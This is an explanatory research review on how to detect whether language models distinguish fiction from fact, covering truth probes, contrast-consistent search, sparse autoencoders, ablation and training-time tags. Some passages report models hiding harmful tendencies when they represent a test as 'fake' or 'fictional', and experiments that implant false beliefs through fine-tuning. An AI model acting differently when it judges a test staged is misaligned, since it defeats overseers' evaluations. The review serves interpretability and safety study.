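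Measuring how the direction scores a lie told inside the story would distinguish between the two interpretations. Suppose a role-play establishes that the moon is inhabited, and the model's character tells friends this but hides it from strangers. The table shows which answer should score higher under each interpretation.

| What the direction measures | Answer to a friend | Answer to a stranger |
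|---|---|---|
| Truth in the real world | Uninhabited | Uninhabited |
| Truth in the story | Inhabited | Inhabited |
| The reply the role calls for | Inhabited | Uninhabited |

An experiment with only the friend can't distinguish the last two rows. The consciousness and chakras conversations have this limitation because the model's role in them is to say what the conversation has established. Lampinen and colleagues could create the missing condition from materials they already have, by adding the opposite-day instruction to the end of the chakras conversation. The role would then call for denying what the conversation has established, and they could see which answer scores higher.

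The researchers' existing results tend to support the idea that the direction tracks truth in the story. Opposite day changes how the model should reply without changing what is true, and the refitted direction still worked. This is weak evidence because the researchers fitted the direction to ignore opposite day. The chakras conversation changes what is true within the exchange, and the direction reversed. In a steering test, however, a related direction, taken just before the answer, pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no conversation and towards "no" after the chakras conversation, which looks more like a change of meaning. After the consciousness conversation, that direction kept its usual effect.

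Under either reading, the network may still represent what is true in the real world. A probe that Jayabahu fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the flag's value perfectly from the same activations. But that probe was trained on more examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, and it may only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested ordinary facts with their probe, which was trained to flag falsehoods told in character. It still separated true answers from false ones when both followed the same instruction to play a character, such as a flat-earther. Many earlier probes failed this test. A model could represent both what is true in the real world and what is true in the story, so the result is compatible with both readings.

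Refitting the probe to each new situation is not a reliable remedy, because the choice of examples can create or remove a reversal. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted to conversations with allies for each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. The low scores would suggest that some of the prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth, but a single probe, fitted once and used for every version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified every test conversation with allies correctly.

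The size of the effects in the character study also depends heavily on the probe. With a probe refitted to the trained Llama model, Open Character Training raised accepted falsehoods by 0.20. The rise was 0.04 with the original probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction on a new scale. Training on harmful advice had a larger effect on atrocity denial with the original probe (0.48) than with a refitted one (0.29). All these figures are positive, so the sign of each effect seems secure.

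## Finding a category without labels and testing whether the network uses it

A probe trained on labelled examples can find only the category those labels define. If an experimenter labels texts as factual or creative, the probe returns a direction for that split, even if the network divides texts differently, such as into narrated and explained. Label-free methods look for structure in the activations, and the experimenter then works out what it corresponds to. With either approach, the experimenter still needs steering or ablation to test whether the network uses what was found.

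### Looking for consistent answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a rule of logic instead of labels. A yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so a direction that represents truth should give opposite values to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

CCS completes each question both ways and records the activations for each version. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

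loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that commits to neither answer. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| Output | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
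| Both answers are false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats are not mammals | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, so CCS can separate true answers from false ones without identifying which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored CCS using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the two groups was more accurate, which requires labels.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers (corrected for a bias towards one option) and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 per cent. But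 after the long conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, a label-free search for consistent answers often did worse than chance.

The two answers can be words other than "Yes" and "No", such as "positive" and "negative", which Burns and colleagues used for film reviews. An experimenter could likewise make two copies of each unlabelled passage, add "This passage is fiction" to one and "This passage is fact" to the other, and search for a direction along which the two copies have opposite values.

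### A loss that any two-way split can minimise

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. Any split of the questions into two groups can be written as a function h that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a first term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and a second term of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, so its loss is the lowest possible. Splitting passages by whether they contain dialogue would therefore minimise the loss just as well as splitting them into fiction and fact.

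The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such split, or that training will find it. A direction that only detects dialogue would fail, because it gives both versions of a passage the same value. For a linear probe to work, the activations have to combine the feature with the answer at the end.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can happen. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts, in the format Burns and colleagues had used, and "Shed" to the other half. Label-free methods had identified the sentiment of the reviews well from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but accuracy fell to chance (50 per cent) when the words were added. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly instead. Two simpler methods, principal components and clustering,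 also identified the added word.

In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, this one closer to fiction, the prompt described a character, Alice, who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a probe may not track a character's beliefs, since a simpler feature could lead to the same predictions. They still expect the problem to affect future methods, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as a model's own knowledge. Facts within a story, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, can be just as consistent, so a consistency rule can't separate them from facts about the real world.

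Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) agrees that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference between the two versions, and that the next most salient one need not be knowledge. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a check on the probe's output. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Feminists advocate equality" and a hostile claim about feminists, and measured how far a probe accepts or rejects both:

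contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, the index is 0.20. If those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77. A high index exposes a probe that has learned something both statements share, such as the word "Banana" at the end of each. But the probe is still trained on the original loss, so the proof still applies to it. In some pairs, the statements differ only by the word "not", and a probe that detected only that word would score a perfect 0 on them.

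As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse for models that had separated the statements well, so an extra token alone can't explain the original scores. Those scores could still come from a detector for the word "not", which would also stop working once the word was gone.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder makes no assumption about logic. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, chosen from a much longer list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the version that researchers use with Google's Gemma 2 models:

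z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first line turns the activations x into a list of feature values z, where σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The second line reconstructs the activations by multiplying each active feature's vector by the feature's value and adding the results. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty of λ for each active feature.

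Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 0.1. The first two can rebuild the activations (3, 4.1) exactly, with a loss of 0.2. The third alone, with a value of 5.08, gives (3.05, 4.06). The squared error is 0.004, so the loss is 0.104. Using the single feature therefore gives the autoencoder a lower loss, even though it discards a small part of the activations.

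A category is therefore likely to get its own feature only if that feature sufficiently reduces the error or the number of active features. Fiction could instead be spread over separate features for dialogue, fairy tales and invented names. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that an autoencoder's features aren't guaranteed to be complete, so a missing fiction feature would not show that the network lacks the category.

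Labels return once somebody has to say what a feature means. Usually a language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a description, and the website Neuronpedia publishes many of these. A feature described as "fictional scenarios" would be a good candidate for testing, but the description is only a hypothesis. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give several examples of how features can mislead:

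- A feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989.
- A feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing, with an AUC of 0.82, responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.
- A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French.

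A feature that seems to represent fiction could actually respond to quotation marks, or only to fiction in English. It needs the same controls as a probe trained on labelled text, such as comparing first-person novels with memoirs.

Features learned without labels do have one potential advantage, which is that they can be right where the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that was active on many sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset. A majority vote of three language models marked 25 per cent of the dataset's labels as wrong. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. In a dataset that labels whole novels as fiction, such a feature might pick out sentences that the novelist sincerely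 asserted, like the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

### Comparisons with labelled probes

If an autoencoder's features match the concepts a network uses, probes built on them should perform better on difficult data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 two-way classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

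They tested whether adding the autoencoder probes would help someone who already had the five classifiers. For each task, they picked the best method on one part of the data and measured its AUC on another. Adding the probes slightly lowered the average AUC when data was plentiful and balanced, and didn't help when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the autoencoder probes showed no advantage when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

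Overall, the autoencoder probes beat the standard classifiers on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Those probes used only the last token, and combining features from all the tokens raised the share to 19.6 per cent. But when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the standard methods all the tokens too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output toward them. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and had a language model write texts containing each concept. The detection test also included texts that used related words in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction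 and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
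| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the difficulty in detection was therefore finding the right feature, but choosing it this way made the method depend on labels again. Word counts did almost as well as the feature chosen with labels. Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularities in text written by language models, which would also affect a study that used generated stories and reports.

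The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference of means did, but it was less than half as effective at steering. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap for truth in the smaller of their two models. A good classifier for fiction may therefore be a poor tool for testing whether a network uses the category.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated the autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the matched features worked almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but less well than prompting. However, they first removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a researcher who starts with a concept such as fiction may not find a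 feature for it.

### Words that a model is disposed to write

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and a summary, *A global workspace in language models*. The paper describes the Jacobian lens, a method that takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. The lens estimates which words an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later in the text.

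To build it, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer's activations at the same position and every later one. These effects form a matrix, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the averaged matrix J and then apply the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

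Here W converts final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the score for "fictional" by 6 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in two others, its average effect is zero, while a direction that raises the score by 2 in all three has an average effect of 2.

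In tests for misbehaviour, the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes ranked highly in the lens, although nobody had trained a probe for them. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that had been hidden. The word "fictional" also appeared in the lens when a model with Anthropic's chat training played a character other than Claude.

This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because removing the representations changed what the model did. However, "fictional" in a safety test means that the situation is staged, not that the author of the text is free to invent. The test emails, for instance, might be fake but still read like ordinary business letters. The lens also covers only single-token words, and a network could distinguish fiction from fact without being any more likely to write "fictional". A first check would be to compare how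 highly "fictional" ranks when a model reads novels and when it reads memoirs.

### Removing a direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation vector x that lies along a direction u of length 1:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

If x = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u · x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting the part along u, which is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), leaves x′ = (1.44, −1.08). Then u · x′ = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so a probe along u gives every text the same score. Information in other directions stays intact. For example, x and x′ both have the value 1.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

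Setting a component to zero doesn't always make it neutral. Suppose factual texts average 2 along a direction and creative texts average 6. Ablation moves both to 0, past the factual average, so it might act as steering and make a creative text look factual. Replacing the component with the midpoint, 4, avoids this.

A failed ablation is also hard to interpret, because a network may store a category in several directions. Suppose that a creative text has the value 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, a factual text has 0 along both, and later layers treat a text as creative if the sum is above 1. Removing one direction lowers the sum for a creative text from 4 to 2, still above the threshold, so the behaviour doesn't change. Removing both lowers it to 0, which does change the behaviour. If the threshold were 3, removing either direction would change the behaviour.

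Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several such directions for truth. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and searched for up to five perpendicular directions. Adding any one of these directions should change the model's answer to false statements from "No" to "Yes", and removing it should change the answer to true statements from "Yes" to "No". The search also penalised changes to the models' responses to unrelated instructions. All combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone.

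To test each cone, they drew 64 random mixtures and removed them one at a time, at every layer and token. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
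| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, removing almost any mixture reversed the answers, which suggests that more than one direction affects judgements of truth. Removing a single direction was enough, so the ablation did not fail, and the results resemble the example with a threshold of 3. But they make it plausible that a network could spread a category over several directions, and that an ablation could therefore fail as in the example with a threshold of 1.

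The evidence for five separate directions is weaker than it looks in the table. Nearly every random mixture contains some of the first direction, so the averages don't show how well the others work alone. Yu and colleagues also point out that every direction after the first is almost exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities are below 0.00000001, while two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Values this small probably come from the search procedure, not the network. "Yes" was also always the correct answer to a true statement, so some directions may control agreement instead of truth. Questions such as "Is this statement false?" would distinguish between the two.

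The same search found no meaningful cone for sentiment. So although truth has several directions, fiction may have only one, and an experimenter would have to test both possibilities.

### Testing the factual–creative distinction

Steering a model with a "creative" direction can easily make it write dialogue and "once upon a time" even if the direction controls only style. A better test is whether steering changes how the model treats the same content.

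An experimenter could again present Staakess in a novel in one run and in a geographical report in another, using the same paragraph about the town in both. The model would then be asked whether a person could visit the town and which region it is in. A model that distinguishes the two presentations should be more likely to answer "no" to the first question after the novel. Its answer to the second should be the same in both runs.

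Adding the creative direction after the report should then make the model less likely to say that a person could visit, and subtracting it after the novel should make the model more likely to say so. Ablating the direction should bring the answers in the two runs closer together. The model should still name the right region throughout, which would show that the intervention hadn't just damaged its memory of the paragraph. The experimenter would have to ablate the direction at every token and layer, because the model could otherwise recover the distinction from the word "novel" at the start. If removing one direction failed, the experimenter would need to remove several at once.

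Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce. Repeating it with a direction that separates registers, such as news and recipes, would show how much comes from style. The effect should also hold for towns and stories that the experimenter didn't use to find the direction.

None of the steering and ablation experiments by Radford, Lepori, Yao, Yu and their colleagues shows that a network uses a factual–creative category, because they concern sentiment, the possibility of events, rhetorical questions and truth. Anthropic's ablation of "fake" and "fictional" comes closest, but Anthropic measured its effect on misbehaviour in staged tests. Applying the lens's direction for "fictional" to the two versions of the Staakess paragraph would show whether it also affects how a model treats an invented town.

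## Marking text as fiction or fact during training

A developer who controls the training can label text as factual or creative in the training data, instead of searching the finished network for such a category. A 2023 forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes this kind of labelling. ("P(DOOM)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post is mainly about unwanted behaviour such as deceit, but it also suggests tags for whole documents, including fiction, research, opinion and "high stakes", because the same behaviour can be welcome in one kind of text and harmful in another. For example, inventing a detail is creative in a story but counts as hallucination in a high-stakes document.

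A classifier would tag the start and end of each passage of a given kind in the training data. The model would then train on the tagged text in the usual way, learning to predict tags from the preceding text and to use tags when predicting the words that follow. When the model generates text, the developer would insert the desired tag at the start and set the probability of unwanted tags to zero.

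Suppose a model is writing a medical answer, and at the start of a new paragraph it gives the factual tag a probability of 0.7 and the fiction tag 0.3. If the developer has banned the fiction tag, the factual tag gets all the probability and the answer continues as factual text. The developer can still record the original 0.3, and the post recommends monitoring such values as a warning. This needs no probe, because the model computes these probabilities as part of its ordinary output.

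The probability that the model gives the fiction tag depends only on the text before the tag, so it is a forecast about the next passage. A single tag at the top of each document would be useless as a warning, because no text comes before it. If a tenth of the training documents are fiction, the model will give the fiction tag a probability of about 0.1 every time. The tags have to recur within a document or come after the text they describe.

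### Control codes

Training on labelled text predates the post. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, and began each sequence with a code for its source or subject, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror after the Horror code and praise for a kitchen tool after the Reviews code. The rest of the prompt was identical, so the code clearly affects the output.

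These codes stand for collections of text, which don't necessarily divide into fact and fiction. For example, the model wrote a political essay when given the code Books and the words "Anarchism is".

Keskar and colleagues also put each web page's address before its text during training, which let them request new pages by making up an address. When they made up a CNN address from September 2007 about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June. The address made the text read like news but did not make it accurate.

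A tag for factual text could easily have the same weakness. In the training data, confident statements and exact references would often follow that tag, so a model may produce both even when it hasn't learned the answer. Banning the fiction tag would stop the model from starting a story, but it might not stop hallucination, which is invention within factual text.

### Conditional training

The forum post's optimism comes from an experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small networks of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce three behaviours: toxic language, the output of personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data. The researchers compared standard training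 with five ways of using these ratings:

| Method | Treatment of badly rated text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keep it, with a "bad" marker in front | Best overall balance between good behaviour and general ability |
| Filtering | Leave out documents with a low average rating | Good behaviour, but a clear loss of ability on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make it less probable | Large improvement for toxicity, small for the others |
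| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight | Slight improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Give it less weight if it is worse than expected | Slight improvement |

In conditional training, developers add a "good" marker to well-rated training sentences, then start the model's output with that marker. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and used a scorer to estimate the probability that each sample was toxic. The average was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training.

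Another language model then wrote ten rounds of prompts designed to provoke bad output. The conditionally trained model did up to ten times better than the standard one on toxicity and personal information, although its scores got worse with each round. It roughly matched the standard model on tests of language understanding but was worse at writing working code.

Starting early also helped. Conditional training from the beginning led to 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the best result from standard training followed by 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning on the ratings. The post concludes that a model should learn such distinctions throughout training rather than at the end.

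This evidence transfers only partly to fiction. An insult or an email address can be identified from its sentence alone, but the sentence about the frozen harbour could be fact or fiction. Korbak and colleagues also found that markers worked substantially better on single sentences than on whole documents, whereas the post proposes applying the fiction tag to roughly whole documents. Korbak and colleagues scored the models' output with the same tools that had rated the training data, so if a tool overlooked some kind of toxic sentence, the model could keep writing such sentences without affecting its score.

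### Inferring the tag from the text

Codes at the start of a text can still help to classify it, if the experimenter runs the model once with each code and compares the results. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule for this:

P(code | text) ∝ P(text | code) × P(code)

Suppose a model gives a short passage a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ after a fiction code and 2⁻⁶³ after a factual one. The passage is then eight times as likely after the fiction code. If fiction and factual text are equally common, the probability that the passage is fiction is 0.89. If only one document in ten is fiction, it falls to 0.47. Keskar and colleagues found that using the true proportions in their data gave the largest sources too much weight, so they treated all sources as equally common.

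The table shows the three sources that the method ranked highest for some of the examples. Names beginning with "r/" refer to Reddit forums, and r/eli5 is for simple explanations. OpenWebText is a general collection of web pages.

| Text | Most likely sources |
|---|---|
| "Global warming is a lie." | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science |
| The same words without the full stop | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
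| "Global warming is a real phenomenon." | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science |
| The opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet | Project Gutenberg, Wikipedia, OpenWebText |

The science forum is among the top three for both the claim and its opposite, and Keskar and colleagues warn that the method does not measure whether a text is true. This is not a drawback for detecting fiction, which depends on the author's stance rather than the truth of the statement. The effect of the full stop is more worrying because it suggests that small features of the wording have a large influence. A detector of this kind needs the same tests as a probe, such as whether it can tell first-person novels from memoirs.

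Tags would also simplify the experiment with the invented town of Staakess. The same paragraph could follow a fiction tag in one run and a factual tag in the other, so any difference in the activations would have to come from that single token. But a model trained with tags has been explicitly taught the category, so the result would provide little evidence about models that learn from untagged text.

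### Web addresses and other metadata

More recently, researchers have added labels to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text, then dropping the addresses at the end of training so that the model also works without them. This made training up to 33 per cent faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt also reduced harmful output. The paper does not explain how the addresses help inside the network.

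A fiction tag contains much less information than a web address, which may make it less useful for speeding up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels, such as addresses or detailed quality scores, made training faster, while coarse ones had no noticeable effect. However, probes predicted a document's topic better from models trained with either kind of label than from a standard model. A coarse label may therefore make a category easier to read from the activations even if it doesn't speed up learning. It is uncertain whether this would hold for fiction, since topic has much clearer verbal cues.

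Information theory gives one reason to expect little from a coarse label. For an ideal predictor, the average amount that a tag can save over a whole document is

H(tag) − H(tag | text)

where H is the uncertainty in bits. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag before reading, which is 1 bit for two equally common kinds of text. In the earlier example with dialogue, a label saves 0.15 bits on the first sentence and 0.12 on the second, and the savings shrink as the text itself reveals its kind. An address from one of a million equally common websites could save up to 20 bits. Real networks are not ideal predictors, so a tag may help them more than this while they are still learning.

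Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with hidden categories that the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels became worse at inferring those categories from a short context. The dialogue example suggests that this happens because, when a tag always states the kind of text, inferring it from the dialogue doesn't improve the model's predictions, so training doesn't teach the model to do it. A model trained on fiction tags might be worse than an ordinary one at recognising an untagged story from its first few lines.

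The first method removes the addresses at the end of training, which should restore some of the incentive. Another option is to tag only some documents. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results for toxicity this way.

### Whether a mark limits what a model learns

A fiction tag would ideally also keep the claims in stories out of a model's answers about the real world. Researchers have tested something similar by marking unreliable or false statements.

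*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of text. Definitions stated which person an alias stood for, and question-answer pairs gave facts about the person referred to by the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those that began with the second never did.

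In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, all correct, each preceded by one of the same two strings. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had followed the reliable string. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs. The model had therefore learned in the first round to learn more from definitions that followed the reliable string. But it did not ignore those that followed the unreliable string, since in the first round they made its answers slightly worse than no definitions at all.

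The researchers also tested whether a linear probe, applied while the model was answering a question about an alias, could tell which string had come with the alias's definition. The probe failed with the usual word order, in which the string came before the alias, but succeeded when the alias came first. So a mark can affect what a model learns without leaving anything that a linear probe can later detect. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that probes find information the network doesn't use.

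In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to accept false claims. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One set of documents, for example, treated 450 °F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, instead of 350 °F. Every generated document began with the same neutral tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. Some tests checked whether the model would use the claim without being asked about it, for example when writing code for a smart oven. Models trained in this way often used the false claims, and for most kinds of claim they also defended them in an argument.

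The exception was claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Models were more likely to give these up under scrutiny, and the models' activations still distinguished these claims from genuine knowledge. A model likewise has strong evidence against talking animals, so stories about them probably need a fiction tag least. The fictional claims a model is most likely to learn as fact are plausible ones, such as an invented detail in a historical novel.

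In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied a mark that contains the claim itself. They wanted a model to accept any claim placed in a "facts" tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on nearly 500 documents for each of 1,025 false claims, and put the claim in a tag before every document. They also included documents with true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

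Whether the model accepted the false claims only when the tag was present depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the network. At all three rates tested, the model accepted the claims equally well with the tag. Without the tag, training at the lowest rate did not make the model accept them more than before, but training at the two higher rates did. A tag that works in one training run could therefore fail in another that uses the same documents.

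The method also worked for claims that were not in the training data. Before training, 9 per cent of answers to simple questions acted on the tagged claim without citing the tag as a source. The share rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model answered. These words were prominent in the original model when the tag held a false claim. In the trained model, they appeared no more for false claims than for true ones.

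At the lowest learning rate, the model treated a claim as true only under the tag. This resembles how a reader handles the facts of a story, and suggests that a network could learn to do the same with a fiction tag. But a reader who accepts that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific still knows that the town is invented, whereas the lens showed no sign that the model represented the tagged claims as false.

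Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the training had damaged the models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They gave each model prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", using 24 real and 24 fictional names, and measured the probability of "real" as the next word. The separation is the average probability for real names minus the average for fictional ones, so averages of 0.9 and 0.2 would give a separation of 0.7.

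Models fine-tuned on untagged documents about a single false claim lost much of this separation. The model trained with tags kept most of it, both for famous fiction and for newly invented names such as the Ondari River. This is some of the best evidence that marking false documents can preserve a model's distinction between what is real and what is not. The tag may not explain the whole difference, since the tagged training also included ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, which Sutradhar and Roger had added to prevent unwanted changes.

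None of these experiments used published fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come a little closer in *Alignment Pretraining*, because their generated documents about AI systems included science-fiction passages and film plots as well as news articles and textbook chapters. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a responsible and a harmful action. The standard model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered this to 9 per cent, and adding ones about badly behaved systems raised it to 51 per cent.

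On questions about situations the documents didn't cover, the well-behaved examples still had a large effect and the badly behaved ones had none. These figures combine all document types, so they don't show how much the fiction contributed. Training on the stories alone, with and without a fiction tag, would show whether fictional examples influence behaviour and whether a tag limits that influence.

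### Classifier errors and mixed texts

The forum post acknowledges that the tags would have all the usual weaknesses of classifiers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 documents are fiction, and a classifier recognises 90 of them but also labels 45 of the 900 factual documents as fiction. A third of the documents tagged as fiction are then factual. Only 10 of the other 865 documents are fiction, but those ten are unlikely to be a random sample. They will probably be stories that read like reports, such as the disguised GPT-4 stories that Piper and Zhou's classifier missed. A model trained on such labels could learn to associate the fiction tag with the vocabulary of fiction, whether or not the text is fictional.

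Information about a text's source could be more reliable than a classifier. A library catalogue may list a book as a novel, and the address of a fan-fiction site makes its contents easy to identify. Metadata conditioning therefore has an advantage over the post's original plan, at least for published texts. Its labels would still be wrong for some pages, such as an essay on a site that mostly hosts stories.

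Many texts also mix fact and invention. A fiction tag on a whole novel would cover its author's sincere assertions, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. An encyclopedia article about SpongeBob SquarePants would get a factual tag, although many of its sentences are true only in the cartoon. Tags for single sentences would handle these cases better, but someone would have to judge from context whether each sentence is meant as a claim about the real world. The post suggests using GPT-4 to label the training data, then training a cheaper model to copy its labels. If GPT-4 can do this for fiction, it can tell fiction from factual text without having trained on the proposed tags.

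The post anticipates this objection. It accepts that a model might learn these distinctions by itself, but argues that tags would make the developer's expectations clearer and harder for a manipulative prompt to override. On this view, the main benefit is control, because a developer can set or ban a tag without first finding a direction in the activations. But changing the set of tags would mean repeating expensive training, so the post recommends trying new ones in fine-tuning first.

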